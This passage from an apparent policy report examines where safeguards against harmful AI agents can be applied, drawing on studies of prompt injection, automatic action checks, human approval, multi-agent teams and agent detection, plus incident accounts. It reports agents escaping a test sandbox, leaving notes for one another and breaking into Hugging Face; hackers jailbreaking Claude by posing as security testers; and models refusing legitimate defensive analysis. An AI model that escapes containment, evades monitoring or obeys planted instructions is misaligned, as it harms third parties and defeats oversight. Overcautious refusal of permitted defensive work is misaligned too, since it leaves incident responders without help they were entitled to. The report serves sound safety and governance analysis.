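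One careful company can do little alone, because an attacker can download a different model. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7% of the hacking tasks, so switching to it would recover about half of the lost 9.5 points. The figures don't cover how much a skilled user could restore by training K3.1 Pro further, which matters more for deciding whether to require such removals by law.

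### Automatic checks in the framework

Most of these experiments test one safeguard on their own set of tasks, so their percentages are not a valid basis for ranking the four points. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that allows a fairer comparison between the model and the framework. Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, with and without the automatic check that each company builds into its framework.

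Without the check, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with an average of 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models. With the check, successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 137 to 42, a rate of 5.83%. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of the three Claude models that had the check. The check greatly reduced successful attacks on a vulnerable model, but changing the model reduced them more. The comparison between OpenAI's two results is more informative than the one between companies, because the attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model and OpenAI has since updated its check.

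How much such a check catches depends heavily on the actions it reviews. Anthropic's check, called auto mode, reviews each action that Claude Code proposes and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It missed 7% of artificial attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that in earlier tests by Anthropic, auto mode missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. It is easy to recognise that a command to delete a database is dangerous, but much harder to tell whether the user meant that database or another one.

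### Asking a person

The traditional alternative is to ask the user before each action. Its weakness is approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them. In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests.

To measure how many dangerous requests get through, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

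Auto mode blocked 937 commands, and the people caught only six that it had missed, so requiring both safeguards would have raised the total to 943. On these figures, a law that added human approval to a good automatic check would add very little protection and would interrupt every user.

People do better when bad requests are common and the consequences are easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading recent bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided whether to allow each action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

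Yan also tested standing rules, which could spare users constant questions by letting them set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". Participants blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes. This is a problem for any law that expects ordinary deployers to define their agents' limits in advance.

Better information also helps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, which closely resembles the invoice case, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals, but a planted note leads the agent to put the full invoice data into the file. The final request, to send a file to an approved auditor, looks harmless.

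| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

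Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each. Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers far more alert than Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. An owner who sees one fraudulent invoice a year would be in a situation more like that of Anthropic's testers.

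Some users stop reviewing their agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Failures of human review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent's actions were approved automatically.

### Teams of agents

Frameworks can also create failures that no test of a single agent would reveal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same tasks to one agent and to a team of nine agents (a manager and eight programmers) running on the same model. It repeated each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

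In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models.

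In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. So neither a good result on one task nor a more capable model predicted how a team would behave on another task.

The researchers used a model to read the transcripts and found that agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the job. They tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed a problem they were less likely to fix it. In the sepsis task, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence was weaker for the recommender.

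Letting the agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help. The best arrangement gave one agent authority over the safety of the whole program and had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. This brought the teams close to the level of a single agent working alone in most cases, although the Opus 4.6 team remained 8 points behind on the recommender. Catching more sepsis cases also increased treatment costs, because more patients were treated.

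Lawyers worry about the "many hands" problem among companies, but it can evidently also arise among copies of one model. The model provider could test its model thoroughly and never see the problem. Whoever assembles the team of agents can appoint a safety lead, and an inspector can check whether they did. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so it would be premature to require a safety lead by law.

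### Limits on what data can reach a tool

Another approach limits what planted text can achieve if it deceives a model. The best-known design is CaMeL (2025), which uses two models. One sees only the owner's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts facts from emails and documents but can't use tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the software running the program labels every piece of data with its source and who may read it, then checks those labels against a set of rules before each tool call.

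Under CaMeL, an email telling the agent to forward messages to a stranger would normally fail, because the plan comes from the owner's request, which doesn't call for forwarding, and the model that reads the email can't add steps. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing about as many tasks as before. If that holds outside the benchmark, CaMeL offers a better tradeoff than the refusals in *SEAM*.

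Others have since extended the design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies it to groups of agents, where planted text might otherwise pass from one agent to the next. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor on a similar principle. It records the data that went into each file, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, one agent's rate of completing harmful actions fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. This gives some experimental support to Kaptein and colleagues' argument that a check should consider the whole sequence of steps.

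CaMeL limits what reaches a tool, but it runs in the framework, so a tool provider can't impose it on a customer who chooses a different framework. The provider can, however, describe its tool accurately so that others can design their checks around what the tool does. Yan had a model sort tools into categories by reading their descriptions, then simulated a ban on each category. The ban missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Those errors came from ordinary descriptions, and a dishonest tool provider could presumably cause more.

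### Telling agents from people

A website can apply special rules to agents only if it can recognise them. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a test website where seven agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. They recorded each visitor's browser settings and how the visitor typed, scrolled and used the mouse, then trained a classifier on four fifths of the sessions. The classifier made no errors on the remaining fifth.

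That result is limited evidence about human visitors, because the final fifth contained only about 109 human sessions. With no errors in 109 sessions, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 2.7%. At that rate, a shop with 100,000 human visitors a day might mistake 2,700 of them for agents. The students were also probably more alike than a shop's customers, and no older people or users of assistive technology seem to have taken part. When the researchers tested the classifier on a kind of task it hadn't seen in training, its score fell from a perfect 1 to between 0.93 and 0.97.

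Wang and colleagues also tried the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which probably identified itself, and the other six agents finished their tasks. None of the seven seemed to be hiding, and the researchers expect detection to become harder as agents behave more like people.

Unlike the other safeguards, even a perfect detector would flag agents whether or not they were doing harm. A shop that blocked every agent the detector flagged would lose every customer who had sent one to buy something.

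### The invoice case

In the invoice case, detection would have shown the bank that an agent was making the payment, but the firm wanted the agent to make it. Refusal training would not have helped, because the owner's request was lawful. Training against prompt injection might have helped, but most tests measure whether planted text can divert an agent from its task, and this email changed only an account number within the task. For the same reason, an automatic check comparing the agent's actions with the owner's wishes could easily have let the payment through.

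CaMeL's separation of the two models would not have stopped the payment by itself either, because the plan would have been to find the supplier's account number and pay $8,000 into it, and the email supplied a number. But CaMeL would have labeled that number as coming from an email rather than the firm's records, so a rule limiting payments to approved accounts would have held the payment until someone checked whether the supplier had really changed banks.

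Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that the owner would decide better if the screen showed that the account number came from an email received that morning. Suppose the firm reviews 1,000 payments, 10 of them fraudulent, and its owner performs as well as their volunteers. With a short description of each payment, the owner would stop 4 or 5 of the frauds and reject about 82 honest payments. The most informative screen would raise those figures to 7 or 8 frauds and about 140 honest payments, which is about 19 more honest payments rejected for each extra fraud stopped. If the framework asked the owner to approve only payments to account numbers that weren't in the firm's records, the owner would see far fewer requests and might have time to telephone the supplier.

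## Market measurements: how concentrated each point is and what it can see

A safeguard that works in an experiment does little good if few agents pass through the point where it is applied. A chokepoint is most useful when a few companies run it, those companies can see what agents are doing, and agents cannot easily avoid it. Researchers have counted models, frameworks, tool servers and website visits, but nobody has counted the agents themselves.

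### Models

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed inventory of finished agents. It covers 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates, most of which were found with AI search tools. To be included, an agent had to be publicly available at the end of 2025, work with little supervision, be able to do general tasks, and be either popular or made by a major company. The index records 45 facts about each agent, taken from public documents. Nearly all 30 run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The main exceptions are agents from Chinese developers that have their own models.

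On this evidence, a rule covering three American companies would reach almost every well-known agent. But the Index gives an obscure product the same weight as ChatGPT, and its selection rules favour large developers. It also leaves out agents built for internal use or for a single trade, so a specialist bookkeeping agent like the small firm's might not qualify.

Outsiders can learn very little about how safe these agents are. Developers have published safety tests of the agent itself for only four of the 30: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also train the model. For 25 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results. Some developers may test privately, but only four developers sent substantive comments when given four weeks to correct their entries.

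Figures on use give a very different picture of concentration. The most detailed come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. A buyer there can switch models by changing one string of text (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, 2026). OpenRouter counts use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the share of its tokens going to the four leading closed-model companies fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, although their token volume grew almost fortyfold. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most-used models there in August were open-weight, seven of them built by Chinese companies.

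OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around. Companies that have contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic don't need a marketplace, so these figures probably understate the closed models' share. That share is also larger when measured by spending instead of tokens. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that open-weight models took 48.4% of OpenRouter's tokens in a week of April 2026 but only 15.3% of spending, which implies that closed models earned about five times as much per token. Neither tokens nor spending is a good measure of harm, since an agent needs few tokens to pay an $8,000 invoice.

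In the worked example with invented numbers, a duty on model providers had a reach of 0.90 and a net benefit of $15.6 million. Using the April figures, its reach would fall to 0.52 and its net benefit to about $6.5 million if the duty covered only closed models and firms used models in the same proportions as OpenRouter's customers. A duty to train models against prompt injection could do better if it also bound the makers of open-weight models, because the training comes with the download and an honest firm has no reason to remove it.

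Someone can still observe the use of an open-weight model if a company hosts it. The models on OpenRouter run on companies' computers, and those companies could keep records or close an account even though the model's maker can't. A law would reach this traffic if it placed duties on whoever runs a model for paying customers, but not if it named only the developer. Mozilla adds that Stripe, the payments company, agreed in August to buy OpenRouter, which would let one company see both the model use and the payments.

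Most buyers don't take advantage of how easy it is to switch. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* reports that only 35.8% of the applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month it covers. Honest developers may therefore stay with a provider that adds a modest safeguard, while someone whose account the provider has closed has a much stronger reason to move.

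Someone who switched from a closed model to an open-weight one would lose only a few months of progress. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for hacking.

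A safeguard that only closed models have can therefore delay a capable criminal by perhaps half a year. That delay might give software makers time to repair security holes that the closed models found first. It does not help against ordinary fraud, because much older models are good enough for that.

### Frameworks

Counts of agent frameworks differ. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, report more than 100 open-source frameworks by October 2025. *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks* (2026) shortlisted 55 from 1,200 code repositories. Both counts exclude the short scripts that programmers write for themselves.

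At least ten of the 15 prominent open-source frameworks studied in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) have a company behind them, which makes the leading frameworks easier to trace to an owner than their licences might suggest. Microsoft has three, LangChain has two, and Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face and CrewAI have one each. The tenth, Langflow, belongs to a company that IBM agreed to buy in 2025. LangChain's main framework is especially central, since about 43% of the 12,594 people who contributed code to any of the 15 contributed to it.

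A regulator could thus find a company to contact about most of these frameworks, even if that company can't control other people's copies. Wang, Xu and their coauthors found that developers commonly combine several frameworks in one agent, so it may be unclear which framework's missing check let a payment through.

A law that covered only widely used frameworks would need to measure use, and the most visible measure, GitHub stars, is poor. Developers give stars to projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to show interest. Zhang and colleagues flagged stars that had two of three signs of being fake, which were coming from an account less than about a week old, coming from an empty profile, or arriving in a burst of at least 50 an hour. They flagged 28% of the stars for Langflow and 17% of those for AutoGPT, an early agent framework. Some of the flagged stars probably reflected genuine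 excitement, but a legal threshold based on stars would be easy to manipulate.

Finished products are less open than the toolkits. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 23 are entirely closed, and the other seven have public framework code. A developer that runs its closed agent on its own servers can watch what the agent does and correct a fault for every customer at once.

Applications that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are highly concentrated on its official software kits, but the kits' maintainers see almost nothing of what agents do, including the payments they make. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 such applications on GitHub and found that 81.1% used one of the official kits. A safer default setting in those kits would spread to many agents as developers updated their software, although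 a developer who disliked the setting could change it.

### Tool servers

An MCP server is a small program that offers agents one or more tools, such as calendar search or money transfer. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole public registry of MCP servers in August 2026 and found 21,643. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, instead collected servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a commercial directory, and by February 2026 had 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

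Most of these tools attract few users. Companies' official servers supply less than 5% of the tools in Stein's collection but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. A duty on established companies such as PayPal, Stripe and Google would cover more than half of the downloads while sparing thousands of hobbyists. The stakes are also rising, because the share of use going to tools that change something, rather than read or analyse data, grew from 27% to 65% in 16 months.

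Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because a developer may install a tool once and call it a million times, or never. Stein's download figures also omit the ready-made connectors inside chatbots and tools that need no installation because they run on their owner's servers. Programming tools account for about 90% of the downloads, so the figures may be a poor guide to the tools that agents use to pay bills.

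Kraishan used a program to search the source code of 14,353 servers for 31 patterns that suggest security flaws. The program flagged serious problems in 11.1% of the servers. Kraishan then checked a sample of the findings by hand, found many false alarms, and lowered the estimate to about 7.6%. The most common serious flaw was accepting requests over a network without checking who sent them.

Servers change often, which is the more worrying result for a regulator. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had altered what they advertised without changing any identifier, and 370 had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. Many owners had presumably changed hosting companies. But a firm that approved a payment tool in March could be sending its requests to somebody else's computer in June, and the firm would not learn of this through the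 protocol. The registry doesn't record what each tool does, so an inspector couldn't reconstruct the change from registry records.

Two studies of servers on the internet seem to disagree about security. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, scanned the internet in July 2026 and audited 414 servers, of which 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard method of controlling access. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 addresses from two registries and reached 76, of which 63 required a login. The difference probably comes from their methods. A scan of the whole internet turns up neglected and experimental servers, and servers without a login are the easiest to audit. Most of Sohail's servers came from Smithery, which puts a login in front of the servers it hosts.

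Sohail also found that 65 of the 76 servers were on Cloudflare's network. To measure concentration, Sohail used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard figure in competition law. It adds up the squares of the companies' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

On this measure of concentration, a market with one company scores 1, and US competition authorities have treated anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated. Sohail's result was 0.736. However, 56 of the 76 servers were Smithery's, and if all of those were on Cloudflare's network, only nine of the other 20 were. The measurements date from June 2025, when there were far fewer servers than there are now.

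Logins make servers safer but also harder to supervise, because an outside inspector can't check what is behind them. A regulator could solve this by requiring providers to give it an account. It would have more trouble with short-lived servers. Padilla found that 41.6% of confirmed servers had disappeared within three days.

### Cloud hosts, card networks and banks

Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 28%, 21% and 14% of worldwide cloud spending in the last quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Their combined share of 63% had been rising by about a point a year. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, also citing Synergy, gives 67% for the second quarter of 2026. That would be a four-point rise in six months, so the two figures may measure slightly different markets.

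The squares of the three 2025 shares add up to 0.14, and the many smaller hosts would raise the total a little. By the standards of competition law, this is at most a moderately concentrated market. For a regulator looking for a chokepoint, it matters more that three companies hold nearly two thirds of the market. But a customer whom all three have turned away can still rent from a smaller host. Cloud spending covers everything from video streaming to payroll, so it is only a rough measure of where agents run.

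Card payments are even more concentrated. In a 2024 lawsuit, the US Justice Department said Visa handled more than 60% of American debit card transactions. In Britain, Visa and Mastercard together carry more than 90% of card payments. But firms seldom pay an $8,000 invoice by card. An ordinary American bank transfer usually passes through one of two clearing operators, the Federal Reserve or The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks. These operators see amounts and account numbers, but they know much less about the customer than a bank does.

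Banks know more, and there are far more of them. The United States had more than 4,000 insured banks in 2025, although the four largest held roughly two fifths of the assets. That concentration helps protect victims, since a few large banks serve many of them, but it helps less in catching thieves, who can open an account at whichever bank checks least carefully.

In April 2025 Visa announced Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard announced Agent Pay, both schemes for payments by agents. Each gives an agent a substitute card number that works only for that agent and within limits the cardholder has set, so the card's issuer can tell that an agent is paying. The networks have said more about their partners than about payment volumes. In December 2025 Visa said it had completed hundreds of agent payments with its partners, on a network that handles more than 200 billion payments a year. An agent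 can bypass these schemes by typing an ordinary card number into a checkout page, and the payment then looks as if the agent's owner made it.

### Agents that identify themselves

Websites seem to receive very few AI agents so far. In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) examined 9.8 million visitors over 30 days and classed 0.2% as agents acting for a person and 44% as other bots. Packer's company sells the detection service that produced these figures, and a higher share of agents would have been better for sales, so the low figure is more believable. But the service can count only agents it recognises, on sites that have installed it, and misses agents that use a company's API instead of its website.

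Agent traffic also comes from few sources. Southern (2026), in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, reports that two companies' agents made most of the agent requests that HUMAN Security, a firm that protects websites, observed in a month. Most of the requests were for product and search pages, and few were at the checkout. If traffic is similarly concentrated elsewhere, persuading two or three companies to label their agents would let websites recognise most of the honest ones.

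Few agents identified themselves to websites when Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 of them. Seven published a stable name and a range of IP addresses that websites could use to check them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

With the signing method now called Web Bot Auth, the operator signs each request with a secret key and publishes a matching key that any website can use to check the signature (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). A program that merely copies the agent's name can't produce a valid signature.

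Adoption has begun but is patchy. Google called its signing of agent requests experimental in May 2026 and limited it to some agents, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Web Bot Auth* (2026). Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October, but few carried a signature by the end of the month, according to Rijo's *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026). The standard is still a draft, and an internet standards group adopted it as a working document only in September, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*.

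Websites can already use the signatures with little work of their own. Akamai, which delivers and protects web pages for other companies, checks the signatures and lets each customer decide whether to admit, delay or block the agent. Many sites have not taken even simpler precautions. DataDome, another security company, sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*).

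Even a valid signature gives less information than the agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose. The security company CHEQ points out that the key belongs to the agent's vendor and doesn't show who the agent is acting for. A bank that received a signed request from the small firm's agent would learn who made the agent, but would still need its own login to know whose money was involved.

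### Private agents

All of these counts are weakest on agents that companies build and run for themselves. There could be many of these. In a 2025 McKinsey survey cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of 1,993 companies said they were at least experimenting with agents. Agents that researchers can't count may still be visible to other companies. If a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent on Claude and buys access directly from Anthropic, the agent appears in neither the Index nor OpenRouter's figures, but Anthropic receives every request.

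The harder case is a firm that runs an open-weight model and its own script on its own computer. Its agent would be missing from every dataset described here, and perhaps only the bank would have a record of the agent's payments. Since nobody knows how common this is, the table's figures for models and tools probably make those points look harder to avoid than they are.

| Point | Concentration | What its operator can see | Ease of avoidance |
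|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Three model families behind nearly all 30 indexed agents, but open-weight models near half of OpenRouter's tokens in April 2026 | Instructions and proposed actions, if customers use its API; nothing after a download | Easy, at the cost of a model some months behind |
| Framework maker | More than 100 open-source frameworks; companies behind at least 10 of 15 leading ones | Nearly everything if it hosts the agent; little or nothing if the customer does | Very easy: copy, edit or write another |
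| Tool provider | 21,643 registered servers; official company servers have 58% of measured downloads | Requests to its own tools | Fairly easy for general tools; harder when one company controls the service |
| Cloud host | Three companies with 63% to 67% of spending | Customer's account and use of computing power | Moderate: smaller hosts or private hardware |
| Card network or clearing operator | Very few in each country | Amounts and accounts, and sometimes that an agent is paying | Hard for ordinary money, but agents can ignore the special schemes |
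| Bank | Thousands in the US, with four very large ones | Customer, payee and payment history | Hard to do without, but thieves can choose a lax one |
| Website or shop | Very many, with a few security companies protecting large numbers of them | The visit, and sometimes a signature naming the agent's vendor | Easy to enter unrecognised; hard to replace if the agent needs that particular site |

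## Incidents: who noticed, who could stop the agent, and who bore the loss

Market figures show what a company at each point could see, and incidents add what companies noticed in practice and how long they took to act. A different kind of party ran the agents in each of four cases from 2025 and 2026: a model provider, a group of state-backed hackers, private individuals and a security start-up.

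Four cases can't show how often agents cause harm, or how often each kind of company catches them. They also make detection look better than it is, because an intrusion becomes public only after somebody has noticed it. Small losses rarely become public. A firm that paid $8,000 to a thief would probably tell its bank and perhaps the police, but it wouldn't publish a technical report.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

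In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet access, and the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the most its models could do. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers and broke into its systems to get them.

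OpenAI was both the model provider and the deployer. It also ran the copy of Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages, through which the agents escaped. For weeks, it was the only company able to understand what was happening.

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed Artifactory, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

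The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July by exploiting flaws in its software and using access keys that its users had left exposed online. Over the next two days they gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test.

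Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the detection to an automated system that uses language models to sort security warnings. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several other tools had produced warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them in time. The security team cut off the agents on 13 July, about two and a half days after the first breach, and the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

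On 17 July, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were behind the intrusion, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert drew its attention to attacks on its own systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the intrusion, which was how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. OpenAI acknowledged this publicly on 21 July.

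Hugging Face could expel the agents from its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out, the agents were taking control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after an alert that day.

Other companies had some power to stop the agents but little information. The agents used an unsecured application as a base for the attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud host, and that the agents did not breach Modal's own systems. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four services that the agents had entered with exposed credentials. The agents also passed instructions through free public websites, using more than a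 hundred single-use addresses at one service, so blocking one address would have achieved very little.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it could not identify the attacker. It did not know which model the agents used, or even whether someone had bypassed a hosted model's safeguards or was running an open-weight model. Cameron's *The five-day gap* describes the five days before OpenAI's announcement, when Hugging Face believed it was under criminal attack. Agent identifiers might not have helped, because the agents logged in with other people's credentials, and a record of whose account made each request would have identified the wrong person.

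Safeguards on other companies' models also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because the evidence contained so much attack code. Its engineers switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that they ran on their own computers. Curl and Rozenshtein's objection that upstream rules are blunt applied here during an emergency. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models. A law requiring model providers to block hacking would need a similar exception, and organisations would have to be able to qualify for it before they were attacked.

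### Who should pay Hugging Face

Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside specialists. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' records and provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence, according to *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026). OpenAI's published accounts describe help with the investigation but no compensation. OpenAI also bore losses, including a pause in training, according to *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath* (Lazarus, 2026).

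Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread out of control and led to its author's conviction. Charging the company is difficult because no person told the agents to break in. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) considers whether a company could still be liable, a question that also matters to Anthropic, whose models entered three organisations' systems during similar tests. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that the same acts by a person would probably have been illegal. It adds that Britain's 1990 hacking law may not cover someone who carelessly releases a dangerous system.

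A civil claim for negligence would not require intent, and Hugging Face could point to the warnings of 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI can afford to pay damages, so Shavell's judgment-proof problem doesn't arise. Liability looks much more workable here than against an anonymous thief.

Delangue said in an interview with CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) that the companies that create agents should be accountable for attacks, and that disclosure of attacks should be mandatory. He also argued that preventing models from being released doesn't work, since this problem arose before release. That is a serious objection to any law whose duties begin when a model goes on the market.

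OpenAI says its usual safeguards would have made a large difference. In its later experiments, adding the framework and instructions that customers use could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. When the first disclosures came out, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to be sceptical of OpenAI's account, partly because a story about a dangerously capable model is also good marketing.

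According to Semafor, an outside investigation by METR found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attacks. But three investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and they collected so much text that METR used AI to analyse it.

A simpler duty would require a company to keep halted tests switched off until it understands what its agents did. The case for this duty doesn't depend on OpenAI's estimates. If OpenAI had followed such a rule after 5 July, the break-in would probably not have happened. An inspector could check whether a company had complied, and the rule would apply to OpenAI because it ran the agents, whether or not it ever sold the model.

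### The spies who used Claude

The model provider was the first to report the second case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by hackers the company linked to the Chinese state. They used Claude against about 30 targets, and Anthropic detected them in mid-September 2025, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025). The targets included government agencies, large technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that the hackers breached a small number of them.

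The hackers connected Claude Code to ordinary security tools through a framework of their own. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions, such as whether to move from studying a target to attacking it. To get past the model's training, the hackers pretended to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences. They also divided the job into steps that looked harmless on their own. The model still made mistakes, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

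Anthropic could recognise the pattern because it could see activity against many targets at once, while each target could see only its own systems. This is an example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect in a private company. Over about ten days, Anthropic investigated, closed the accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It published its findings in November. Some security researchers complained that it had released no technical details that other companies could use to look for the same intruders.

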